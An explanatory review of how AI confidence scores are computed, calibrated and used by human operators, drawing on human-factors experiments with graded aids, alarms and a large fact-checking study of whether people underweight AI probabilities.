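# Do People Ignore AI Confidence Scores, and Can the Scores Still Help Them Monitor AI?

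## What does a confidence score tell the person overseeing an AI?

A confidence score is an AI system's estimate of how likely each output is to be correct. A program that reads chest X-rays may label one image "pneumonia, 92%" and the next "pneumonia, 58%". A language model may answer a question and give its answer a confidence score of 80%. The score usually appears beside the output, where a person can see it and decide whether to accept the output, check it or overrule it. Researchers call this person the operator, whether they are a pilot watching an autopilot or a clerk using a chatbot.

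Operators rarely know which of an AI's outputs are wrong. A test result of 90% accuracy describes the system as a whole but does not identify the failures. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that people therefore have to rely on signals attached to each case, and that confidence scores are among the most useful of these. Designers hope that the score will improve individual decisions and also serve as a monitoring signal, a quantity that someone watches to find out whether the AI's outputs are still correct in the conditions where it is being used. Both uses depend on what the score measures and what operators do with it. Findings on operators' behaviour conflict. Some studies find no benefit from showing scores, some find that people give them too little weight, and others find that people make errors by following them.

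### Where the score comes from

The oldest kind of score comes from classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. A typical classifier computes a raw number z_j for each category j, then converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one, using p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_l). It outputs the category with the highest probability and uses that probability as the score. Some designers instead run several versions of the model and measure how much the answers vary.

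A language model's confidence score can be obtained in several ways. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can read the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of these probabilities so that long answers do not score low merely because they are long. A user can also ask the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure", which researchers call stated or verbalized confidence. A third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, drew 20 responses per question from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and computed both the share that agreed and the average stated percentage.

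These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text placed before each answer when they read the token probabilities. The average score was about 15% when that text was just the question, and about 73% when it was the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

Stated confidence has a different weakness, since the percentage is generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model how people express certainty, which doesn't indicate how often that certainty is justified. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. However, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported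 Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which stated confidence outperformed token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions.

Even the formula for "confidence" varies. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited two "typed decision models", a new class of systems that choose among options supplied by the caller and return a probability for each. Suppose such a system gives four options 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. One formula in use reports the top probability, 70%. Another rescales that probability so that pure guessing counts as zero, giving 60%. A third measures how concentrated the whole distribution is, giving about 32%. An operator who sees only "confidence: 32%" could easily mistake a clear favourite for a poor guess.

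### Calibration

A score is calibrated when it matches actual accuracy: of all the outputs marked 80%, 80% are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts outputs into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

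Suppose half of a system's outputs carry a score of 90% but are right 80% of the time, while the other half carry a score of 60% and are right 60% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.05. The ECE depends on how the analyst groups scores into bins, and Brom and Weigang note that it comes out too high when bins hold few cases. They also stress that calibration is a property of groups of answers. A score of 97% on a single decision therefore does not guarantee that the decision is right.

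Calibration also depends on the material and its language. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, asked several models to find false or unsupported statements in AI-written text. Among the five decision models, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for only 15%. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared stated and token-based scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test. The two were about equally well calibrated in English, but in African languages stated confidence had an ECE of 0.56 and token probability had one of 0.43, both very large errors. An operator therefore cannot assume that a calibration result holds in conditions other than those tested.

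### Discrimination

Discrimination, which some psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well the score separates right outputs from wrong ones. The common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means the score does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

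A calibrated system can have no discrimination at all. Take two systems that are each right on 900 of 1,000 cases:

| System | Score | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| B | 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| B | 97.5% | 800 | 780 | 20 |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. System A's AUROC is 0.5, because every output has the same score, while System B's is about 0.83. An operator with time to check 200 outputs would have to pick System A's at random and would find about 20 of its 100 errors. With System B, the operator can check the 200 outputs marked 60% and will find 80 errors. The other 120 checks go to correct outputs, and 20 errors remain among the outputs marked 97.5%.

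The scores of most real systems fall well short of perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, collected AUROC values for language models answering factual questions, and most were between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Withholding enough low-scoring answers to cut the error rate to 5% meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones. AUROC is higher on easier tasks. Brom and Weigang measured 0.80 to 0.96 when systems identified what a user wanted from a short command. In the study by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave 88% of its decisions a score of 90% or more. An operator who checked only the lower-scoring decisions would have missed 69% of its errors.

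Engineers can often repair calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but discrimination is harder to add. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 placement decisions by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model's average confidence score was 97%, although only 53% of the decisions were right. Rescaling lowered the average score to 53% and cut the ECE from 0.44 to 0.16, but the AUROC barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.62. The rescaled scores matched the overall error rate more closely but were no better for identifying which decisions were wrong.

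### How an ideal operator would use the score

Operators usually have some evidence of their own. Probability theory gives a rule for combining it with the score, and the rule is easiest to state in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Suppose that the AI reports a 90% probability that a claim is true, which is odds of 9 to 1. The operator's own evidence points to "false" with 70% probability, so the odds of "true" on that evidence are 3 to 7. If the claim was as likely true as false before anyone looked, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the operator should multiply:

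9 × 3/7 = 27/7

Odds of 27 to 7 equal a probability of 27/34, or about 79%, so the ideal operator leans towards "true" but with less certainty than the AI reported. Averaging the AI's 90% with the operator's 30% would give 60%, which gives too little weight to the AI's much stronger evidence.

Multiplying the odds works only under certain conditions. If three quarters of such claims are true, and both estimates already allow for this, multiplying counts the background rate twice. The operator must then divide by the prior odds of 3, which leaves odds of 9/7, or a probability of 56%. If the AI and the operator have studied the same blurred photograph, multiplying counts the shared evidence twice. If the AI's outputs marked 90% are right only 70% of the time, the AI's true odds are 7/3 and the product is exactly 1, so the operator should be undecided.

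Li and Steyvers analyse a simpler choice, in which the operator either keeps their own answer or adopts the AI's. The operator does best by adopting the AI's answer when its score is above the level at which the two are equally accurate, and keeping their own when it is below. An operator who is right 75% of the time on every kind of case would replace System B's answers in the 200 cases marked 60% and accept the other 800. The expected result is 150 + 780 = 930 right answers, against 900 for the AI alone. With System A, the same operator can do no better than accept every answer.

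### Why designers expect the score to support oversight

The case for displaying confidence comes from decades of problems with automation in cockpits and control rooms. People who supervise a reliable machine tend to lose track of what it is doing and struggle to step in when it fails. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI makes this problem worse. People normally judge information by its source, its age, and signs of noise or conflict, but a chatbot that answers everything in the same fluent prose hides these cues. Endsley therefore recommends that AI systems explicitly show users how reliable the information is and how confident the system is in its assessments.

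*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report on research needs for military teams, similarly proposes that an AI system may need a model of its own performance so that it can call on a human when necessary or attach accurate confidence levels to its outputs. The report's summary adds that real-time transparency, meaning a display of what the system is doing and how well, significantly offsets the problems of people who have fallen out of the loop.

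That finding concerns transparency in general. The committee listed how to communicate confidence levels effectively among the subjects that still needed research, so its report supports the idea as a promising but unproven design. Endsley also warned that a transparent display may fail if operators have come to rely on the AI and are looking elsewhere.

### How experiments measure the operator's response

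Most of the evidence comes from a standard experiment that psychologists developed to study advice between people. The participant gives an answer, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 used this kind of multi-step procedure. To isolate the effect of the confidence score, researchers need a comparison group that sees the AI's answer without a score, or groups whose scores differ in quality.

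Li and Steyvers ran an experiment with 110 online participants, who watched coloured dots move down a screen and judged which of four colours was most common. After giving an answer and their own confidence, participants saw the AI's answer with its confidence score and could revise theirs. When the AI was 66% accurate, participants' final accuracy was 67% if the score did not distinguish the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and 78% if it did so almost perfectly. Participants also reached 78% with an AI that was only 55% accurate but whose score distinguished right from wrong answers almost perfectly. This shows that people can use a good score, but these participants learned the correct answer after every trial, which gave them an unusually good chance to discover how informative the scores were.

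Several measures describe what participants do, and they can give different impressions of the same behaviour. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 true-or-false cases. A participant's first answer differs from the AI's in 30 cases, of which the AI is right in 20 and wrong in 10. The participant then switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 20 and 6 of the 10, and changes no other answers.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
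|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 91/100 = 91% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 21/30 = 70% |
| Over-reliance | switches to wrong advice ÷ disagreements in which the AI was wrong | 6/10 = 60% |
| Under-reliance | refusals of right advice ÷ disagreements in which the AI was right | 5/20 = 25% |
| Final accuracy | right final answers ÷ all cases | 79/100 = 79% |

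*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives the formulas for agreement, switching and accuracy, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gives those for over-reliance and under-reliance. Advice raised this imaginary participant's accuracy from 70% to 79%, still below the 80% the AI scored alone. Two papers that both report "over-reliance" may be measuring different things, because some studies count every wrong output the person ends up accepting, including those where the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start. By that count, over-reliance is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and under-reliance falls to 5 out of 80, or 6%.

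For answers on a continuous scale, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by how far their first answer was from it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it alongside the switch fraction. Someone who starts at 30%, is advised 90% and ends at 60% has a weight of 0.5. In the odds example above, the ideal move was from 30% to 79%, a weight of about 0.82.

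When people see the AI's output from the start, researchers have no first answer to compare with the final one. They can instead record the override rate (the share of AI outputs that operators reject or change) or estimate the missing first answers from a control group that worked without AI, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) did for some of its data. The override rate is easy to collect but also easy to misread, because it includes rejections of correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

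These results are limited because 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, and 7 simulated the AI. They show how people respond to a score on an unfamiliar task with little at stake, and professionals may respond differently.

### Four things that "ignoring the score" can mean

When someone reports that people ignore confidence scores, the claim may refer to any of four kinds of behaviour.

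The plainest way to ignore a confidence score is not to notice it. The National Academies report uses Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives something, understands what it means, and then projects what will happen next. An operator who doesn't notice the score fails at the first stage, perception. The operator's decisions will then be unrelated to the score, but they would also be unrelated if the operator read the score and dismissed it. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to track the operator's gaze or ask afterwards what the display showed.

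An operator may also notice the score but underweight it, which means moving their judgement towards the AI's stated probability by less than the evidence warrants. The person who stops at 60% when the odds imply 79% has done this. Detecting underweighting requires a benchmark for how far the operator should move, and that benchmark depends on the assumptions about prior odds, independence and calibration described above.

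An operator might instead use the scores crudely, accepting everything above 80% and distrusting everything below, and so treating 81% and 99% the same. This loses no information with System B, which gives only two scores, one on each side of the cutoff. With a finely graded score, it discards information, which is most harmful when a wrong decision would have serious consequences and the difference between 81% and 99% ought to matter.

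Lastly, operators may respond to the score and still decide no better. They aren't really ignoring it, but researchers who measure only final accuracy cannot distinguish this from the other three possibilities. The score may do a poor job of separating the AI's correct answers from its errors, so the operator takes extra care with the wrong cases. Or the operator may be no more accurate than the AI on the low-scoring cases. If the operator of System B is right on only 55% of the 200 low-scoring cases, taking them over yields 110 right answers, where the AI alone had 120. Xu and colleagues observed this with GPT-5-mini. On the questions where it was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, while people working without help were right 28.4% of the time.

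## What did operators do when automated aids reported their confidence?

Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, tested confidence displays long before language models existed. They usually simulated the automated aid, which let them set exactly how often it was right at each level of confidence. Their results show how people use confidence displays of known accuracy.

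### An adviser that was "somewhat" or "highly" confident

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 undergraduates to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. The students compared the vehicles' travel time, fuel consumption and visibility to outsiders, taking into account the importance of each factor and conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender recommended one vehicle as Plan A, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The Recommender was right on 75% of missions. After every mission, the students learned whether the Recommender's choice and their own had been right.

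For 67 of the students, each recommendation also carried a label, "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%, and the recommendations were right at those rates. The other 64 students saw no labels. The two labels appeared equally often, so the 200 missions would include 90 right and 10 wrong recommendations with the higher label, and 60 right and 40 wrong with the lower. That gives an AUROC of 0.70, at the bottom of the range that Yona and colleagues found typical of language models answering factual questions.

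Overall, the labels brought no detectable benefit. Students who saw them accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice about as often as students who did not, and the two groups had similar decision times, workload ratings and trust. But when the Recommender's advice was labelled only "somewhat confident", the students who saw the labels accepted less of its right advice, rejected more of its wrong advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. They ignored the labels only in the weakest sense, in that they responded to them without making better decisions overall.

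### Sensitivity and response criterion

Signal detection theory explains how people can change their behaviour without becoming more accurate. It treats a yes-or-no decision as a comparison between evidence and a threshold, called the response criterion. In the vehicle task, a student accepts a recommendation if the evidence that it is right meets the threshold. Accepting a right recommendation is a hit, and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm. Some wrong recommendations look better than some right ones, so no threshold avoids every error.

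The theory separates a person's ability to tell the two cases apart, called sensitivity or d′, from the position of the criterion, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If the same person becomes more willing to say yes, their hits might rise to 93% and their false alarms to 31%. Their d′ would still be about 2, but c would fall to about −0.5.

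The labels in the vehicle experiment changed c. Students were much readier to agree with "highly confident" advice, but their d′ did not differ reliably between the two labels. An imaginary student shows how the gains and losses can offset each other:

| Label | Advice | Missions | Correct choices without labels | Correct choices with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | Right | 60 | 48 | 44 |
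| Somewhat confident | Wrong | 40 | 24 | 28 |
| Highly confident | Right | 90 | 72 | 77 |
| Highly confident | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | | 200 | 150 | 154 |

When the lower label appears, the student becomes more sceptical and catches four more errors, but also rejects four more good recommendations. The higher label makes the student more accepting, which helps slightly because few recommendations with that label are wrong. Accuracy rises from 75% to 77%. A comparison between groups of 67 and 64 people could easily fail to detect a gain that small, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. But this student could have made 162 correct choices, or 81%, by accepting every "highly confident" recommendation and judging the others as before.

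### Showing the adviser's reasoning

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested an alternative to the labels, a fuller display of how the Recommender had reached its advice. Every student used a basic display for 100 missions and the fuller one for the other 100. The fuller display showed which vehicle the Recommender rated best on each factor, with bar charts of its calculations and the conditions it had taken into account. If the map showed rain on a vehicle's route but the chart contained no rain symbol, the student could see that the Recommender had not accounted for the rain. On a tenth of the missions where its advice was right, the Recommender made a mistake that did not change its choice.

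This display improved performance. Students accepted more of the Recommender's right advice, and their d′ rose by about a third of a standard deviation. They also made correct decisions faster, found the work less demanding and trusted the Recommender more. However, they rejected no more of its wrong advice than before, and they became more inclined to agree with it overall. Such a display may therefore not help people catch an AI's errors, even if it improves overall accuracy.

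The researchers found no sign that the labels and the reasoning worked together. They had expected students to look closely when they saw a "somewhat confident" label, and then to use the charts to see what had gone wrong. Instead, low-confidence advice had much the same effect on students' choices whichever display they were using.

### Graded and binary cues from a 93% reliable aid

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports earlier experiments with a simpler task and a better aid. Participants saw images made of blue and orange dots and judged which colour was more common. Each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour, so mostly blue and mostly orange images looked very alike. On some blocks of trials, participants first saw a judgement from an automated aid that was right 93% of the time.

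The first experiment had 40 participants and used a graded aid, which gave a colour and a number, such as "Orange 2.14". The instructions explained that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the second experiment, with 37 new participants, the aid gave only the colour. In the third, with another 36, it gave the number again, and participants earned points for correct answers.

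The aid helped in all three experiments. In the first, participants working alone recognised 82% of the orange images and mistook 14% of the blue ones for orange. With the aid, these figures were 90% and 10%. Averaged over the two colours, accuracy rose from 84% to 90%, but participants would have done even better by copying the aid every time.

The number did not add to this benefit. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 with the number, by 0.55 with the plain colour alone, and by 0.58 with the number and the points. The 95% interval for the difference between the first two experiments ran from 0.27 in favour of the number to 0.41 against it, so a modest benefit from the number is still possible. But participants' d′ was about 1.0 lower than it would have been if they had used the number ideally.

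The aid's rating was very informative. The aid drew its evidence from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1.5 for orange images and −1.5 for blue ones. If the two colours are equally common, the odds that a judgement with rating x is right are exp(3x) to 1. These odds are about 600 to 1 for a rating of 2.14 but less than 2 to 1 for a rating of 0.2.

Participants could have benefited from the ratings without calculating these odds. Bartlett and McCarley suggest a cutoff rule like the one Li and Steyvers analysed, in which people follow the aid when its rating is high and otherwise rely on their own judgement. For someone who is right 84% of the time, the best cutoff is a rating of about 0.56. About 15% of the aid's judgements fall below it, and only 69% of those are right. By following the rule, that person would be right on nearly 96% of images, provided their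 errors were independent of the aid's.

Bartlett and McCarley conclude that participants probably ignored the numbers entirely, perhaps to save effort. They infer this because they found no difference between the experiments and performance fell far below the ideal. But the groups in the vehicle experiment also did not differ, even though the students were responding to the labels. A firmer test would be whether participants agreed more often with higher-rated advice.

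Another possible explanation was that participants did not understand the number, since nobody had told them what a rating of 2.14 meant as a probability. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) tested this with the same kind of task and another 93% reliable aid. Across three experiments, they displayed the aid's certainty as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal description, or words combined with a spatial display. Performance was similar with all five formats and far below the ideal. A likelihood ratio of 39 to 1 is much easier to interpret than a raw score, so confusion about the scale is unlikely to be the main reason people gained so little.

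### Seven benchmarks for using an aid

To find out how far participants fell short, Bartlett and McCarley compared them with seven models of how two decision makers might combine their judgements. In the best of these, optimal weighting, the operator averages their own evidence with the aid's and gives each a weight proportional to its sensitivity. If the two make independent errors, the resulting sensitivity is:

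d′ = √(d′_operator² + d′_aid²)

An operator with a d′ of 2 is right about 84% of the time, and an aid with a d′ of 3 is right 93% of the time. Together they can reach a d′ of √13, or about 3.6, which corresponds to about 96% accuracy.

For each of the seven models, the table shows predicted d′ minus participants' actual d′, pooled over the three experiments. A positive number means people did worse than the model predicted.

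| Model | How the operator decides | Predicted minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sets of evidence, giving more weight to the more sensitive party | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both sets of evidence with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Uses only the aid's yes or no, and shifts the criterion by the ideal amount | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "no" only if both the operator and the aid judge "no" | +0.46 |
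| Best decides | Always follows whichever of the two is more sensitive | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Defers to the aid on 93% of trials, the rate at which it is right | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles every disagreement at random | −0.27 |

Only the two weighting models use the graded evidence, and people performed far worse than either predicted. Trouble finding the right weights can't explain the shortfall, because uniform weighting performs almost as well as optimal weighting. People also did worse than three of the models that need only a yes or no and involve no random choices: the ideal criterion shift, the no/no rule and following the better party.

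Probability matching came closest to predicting participants' performance, but they were probably not using that strategy. Someone who defers to the aid on 93% of trials agrees with it far more consistently than they did. Bartlett and McCarley therefore recommend probability matching as a rough way for designers to predict how well people will perform with an aid, but not as an explanation of how people decide.

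### Shifting the criterion too little, or deferring on some trials

One account is that people move their criterion toward the aid's advice, but not far enough. When a 93% reliable aid reports "orange", an operator should answer "blue" only if their own evidence favours blue by at least 13 to 1. The ideal criterion for the participants was about 1.19 standard deviations from neutral. Bartlett and McCarley fitted this model to the data and estimated shifts of 0.54 and 0.60, about half the ideal. With a shift that size, an operator with a d′ of 2 would overrule the aid when their own evidence was only about 3 to 1 against it.

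The other account is that people defer to the aid completely on some trials and ignore it on others. A person might copy the aid on 60% of trials and judge the rest themselves. This can look like a criterion shift when a researcher averages over many trials, because any strategy that favours agreement makes people say "orange" more often after the aid reports it.

The two models fitted the data almost equally well. However, the deferral model did so only with deferral rates spread evenly from near zero to near 100%, which meant participants had no common tendency. Under the criterion-shift model, participants consistently shifted their criterion too little. Bartlett and McCarley think this consistent pattern is more plausible, and it agrees with older findings that people adjust their criterion too little when the frequency of signals or the payoffs change. This is a reason to lean towards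 the criterion-shift account, but it isn't conclusive.

A better test would vary how clear the images are. Someone who shifts their criterion will overrule the aid more often when their own evidence is strong, while someone who defers at a fixed rate will overrule it just as often when they are almost guessing. People might also do both, and *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) included this as a third model.

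Which account is right matters for confidence displays. A person who defers on a fixed 60% of trials accepts 60% of the judgements whether their odds are 600 to 1 or below 2 to 1. That person gains nothing from the rating, however clearly it is displayed, because the decision to defer does not depend on it. An operator who shifts the criterion can use the rating by moving the criterion a long way when the rating is high and hardly at all when it is low. People who defer could use the rating too, but only if they deferred more often when the aid was more certain.

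The students in the vehicle experiment agreed with the aid more often when the label showed higher confidence, so they cannot have been deferring at a fixed rate. They were told in training what the two labels meant, and a quarter of the advice they received was wrong. The participants judging dots saw a finely graded number from an aid that was wrong only 7% of the time, and may have had less reason to learn how to use the number. No experiment has yet changed these features one at a time, so this explanation of the difference is a conjecture.

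### More reliable aids and harder tasks

*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved performance. But people used the 60% aid almost as well as possible, while they used the most reliable aids very inefficiently.

The irony in the title arises because ignoring a poor aid barely hurts performance. By the optimal-weighting formula, a 60% reliable aid can raise an operator's d′ only from 2 to about 2.06, while a 96% reliable one can raise it to about 4. A person who gives every aid too little weight will therefore perform close to the ideal with the first but lose much of the benefit of the second.

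*Leaving money on the table* (2025) extended this finding in an experiment with 127 people that varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Participants fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They did not increase their use of the aid enough as it became more useful or as they needed it more, which noticeably lowered their accuracy.

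*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) used a more realistic task than the experiments with dots on a screen. People searched simulated baggage scans with an automated aid, and their performance was far below the ideal and lower than in the abstract experiments. These three studies measured the use of aids in general, so they do not show how people respond to confidence displays. They do suggest that operators who give too little weight to a good aid would need to rely on it much more before a confidence display could bring its full benefit.

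### Pilots and icing

Some experiments found a benefit. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tested pilots with a neural-network aid for detecting and handling in-flight icing. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. Others also saw a continually updated graph showing whether its current confidence was high, variable or low. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' account of the study, the pilots with the graph were less likely to follow the aid when it was wrong.

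Many of these pilots used the confidence information crudely. A common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, including the advice that was right. This still worked fairly well because low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, compared with 89% for high-confidence advice. When only one of two options is correct, rejecting 100 low-confidence recommendations gives 75 right decisions, while accepting them all gives 25.

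The same habit would have been harmful in the vehicle experiment, where low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time. Rejecting all of it would have produced 40 right decisions in 100, compared with 60 from accepting all of it. If low-confidence advice is right only 25% of the time, the operator does better by doing the opposite of what the aid advises. At 60%, the label is only a reason to check more carefully, and the benefit depends on how well the operator can check. This could explain much of the difference between the two results, although the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and displays.

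### Graded alarms

Alarms are a special case of the same design. Designers often make binary alarms, which are either on or off, very sensitive so that they miss few dangers, but this also produces many false alerts. People then learn to respond slowly or not at all, which is called the "cry-wolf" effect. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, might use three levels, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high". It can separate alerts that are nearly always true from those that are often false, so the operator can act at once on the first kind and check or postpone the second.

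Tatasciore and colleagues cite two German studies from 2014 in which graded alarms led to better performance than binary ones. In the first, by Wiczorek and Manzey, people also depended more on alerts that signalled a higher likelihood. The second, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, compared a binary alarm with alarms of three and four levels. Bartlett and McCarley, however, list this second study among the failures to replicate the benefit of graded alarms.

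Adding more levels may not add more benefit. In *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey attributed the advantage of three-level alarms over highly sensitive binary ones to clearer response strategies and better separation of true alerts from false ones. They also suggested that people given four levels might simplify the task by responding to two of them in the same way, which would leave the extra level's information unused.

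The clearest negative result comes from a 2007 aviation study, Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, a stand-in for flying, while they watched a small traffic display for possible collisions. A two-level alert signalled conflict or no conflict, and a three-level alert added a middle warning for borderline cases. Twelve pilots took part in each of two experiments. The system produced equal numbers of false alarms and misses in the first experiment, and four times as many false alarms as misses in the second.

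The three-level alert did not generally help pilots detect conflicts, and it sometimes made their performance worse. In the first experiment, average tracking error was slightly higher with it (282 compared with 265). Pilots responded to conflicts faster with the three-level alert when the tracking task was easy but more slowly when it was hard. In the second experiment, the three-level alert made pilots less accurate at detecting conflicts when tracking was difficult. The sample of twelve people was small, but the results suggest a disadvantage rather than a benefit too small to detect.

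The accuracy of the alerts may explain much of this. In the first experiment, the counts that Wickens and Colcombe list work out to 78% true alerts for the two-level system and 81% for the highest level of the three-level system. In the second, the figures were 72% and 71%. The top warning was therefore about as trustworthy as an ordinary alert, and the middle warning was true about half the time, so pilots had an extra signal to interpret but learned very little from it.

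Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that graded information may help mainly when people have a second task and little time to check the aid's advice, as in the 2014 alarm studies. The pilots in this experiment had a demanding second task and still did not benefit, so a heavy workload is not enough. The levels must also distinguish trustworthy alerts from doubtful ones.

Researchers have also used the same general name for different kinds of probability they showed people. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) had 60 participants steer a swarm of simulated drones while an automated detector looked for threats in photographs. Some participants learned how often the detector was right overall, and others learned how often an alert, or the absence of one, was right. A third group learned how often the detector gave an alert when a threat was present and how often it gave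 none when there was no threat. This group relied on the detector less appropriately and scored lower than the others.

A hit rate does not answer the question that an operator faces when an alarm sounds. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that detects 95% of threats and correctly clears 95% of harmless bags, in an airport where 1% of bags contain a threat. The chance that an alarm is true is:

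(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 16%

An operator who sees only "95%" has to know how rare threats are and do this calculation, which people find very difficult. A confidence score for each case avoids the problem if it gives the probability that the current output is correct, as the labels in the vehicle experiment did. The students in that experiment acted on the labels, but their decisions still didn't measurably improve.

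## Do people give an AI's stated probability enough weight?

It is hard to prove that people give a confidence score too little weight, because the ideal response to the score depends on their own evidence, which nobody else can see. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky avoid this problem in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) with a test that uses only people's accuracy. They applied the test in a large fact-checking experiment and updated their analysis in August 2026.

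### A test based on accuracy

In a task with two possible answers, such as judging whether a statement is true or false, an AI reports a calibrated probability x that the statement is true. V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. Researchers can estimate V(x) by showing people many different probabilities and recording how often they are right at each one.

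The baseline is a person who copies the AI, answering "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when it is below. That person is right with probability x in the first case and 1 − x in the second, or max{x, 1 − x}. They are right 90% of the time when the score is 90%, and 80% of the time when it is 20%.

A person who combined the score correctly with their own evidence would overrule the AI only when the opposite answer was more likely to be right. Such decisions raise accuracy on average, so V(x) could not fall below max{x, 1 − x}. If V(x) does fall below this level, people must be overruling the AI on evidence too weak to justify doing so. A desire to save effort can't explain the shortfall, because copying the AI's answer takes almost no work.

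Suppose an AI gives 100 statements a score of 90% each, and a person overrules it on 20 of them. The AI was wrong on 6 of those 20 and on 4 of the other 80. The person catches 6 of the AI's 10 errors but also rejects 14 correct outputs, and so finishes with 82 right answers instead of the 90 they would have had by accepting every output.

The test can prove underweighting but cannot rule it out. When the score is 90%, someone who is right 92% of the time passes, even if combining the evidence perfectly would have made them right 95% of the time. The test also assumes that the scores are calibrated and that people are trying to be accurate.

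### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 US adults online and asked each to judge 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of them true. Each statement appeared beside a probability that it was true from GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The researchers computed this probability from the model's token probabilities and rescaled it to match how often such statements were true. Participants could search the web before using a slider to report their own probability.

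The researchers took unusual care to make the score credible. They told participants that it was calibrated, tested whether they had understood this, and showed them the correct answer after every statement. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate probability estimates improved their chance of winning another $20.

Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost exactly the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI. When the AI's probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so their own research was useful. But when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by copying the AI. At 81%, for example, they were right about 79% of the time. Moehring told Krass that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true (*Research Shows Human-AI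 Shortcomings*, 2025).

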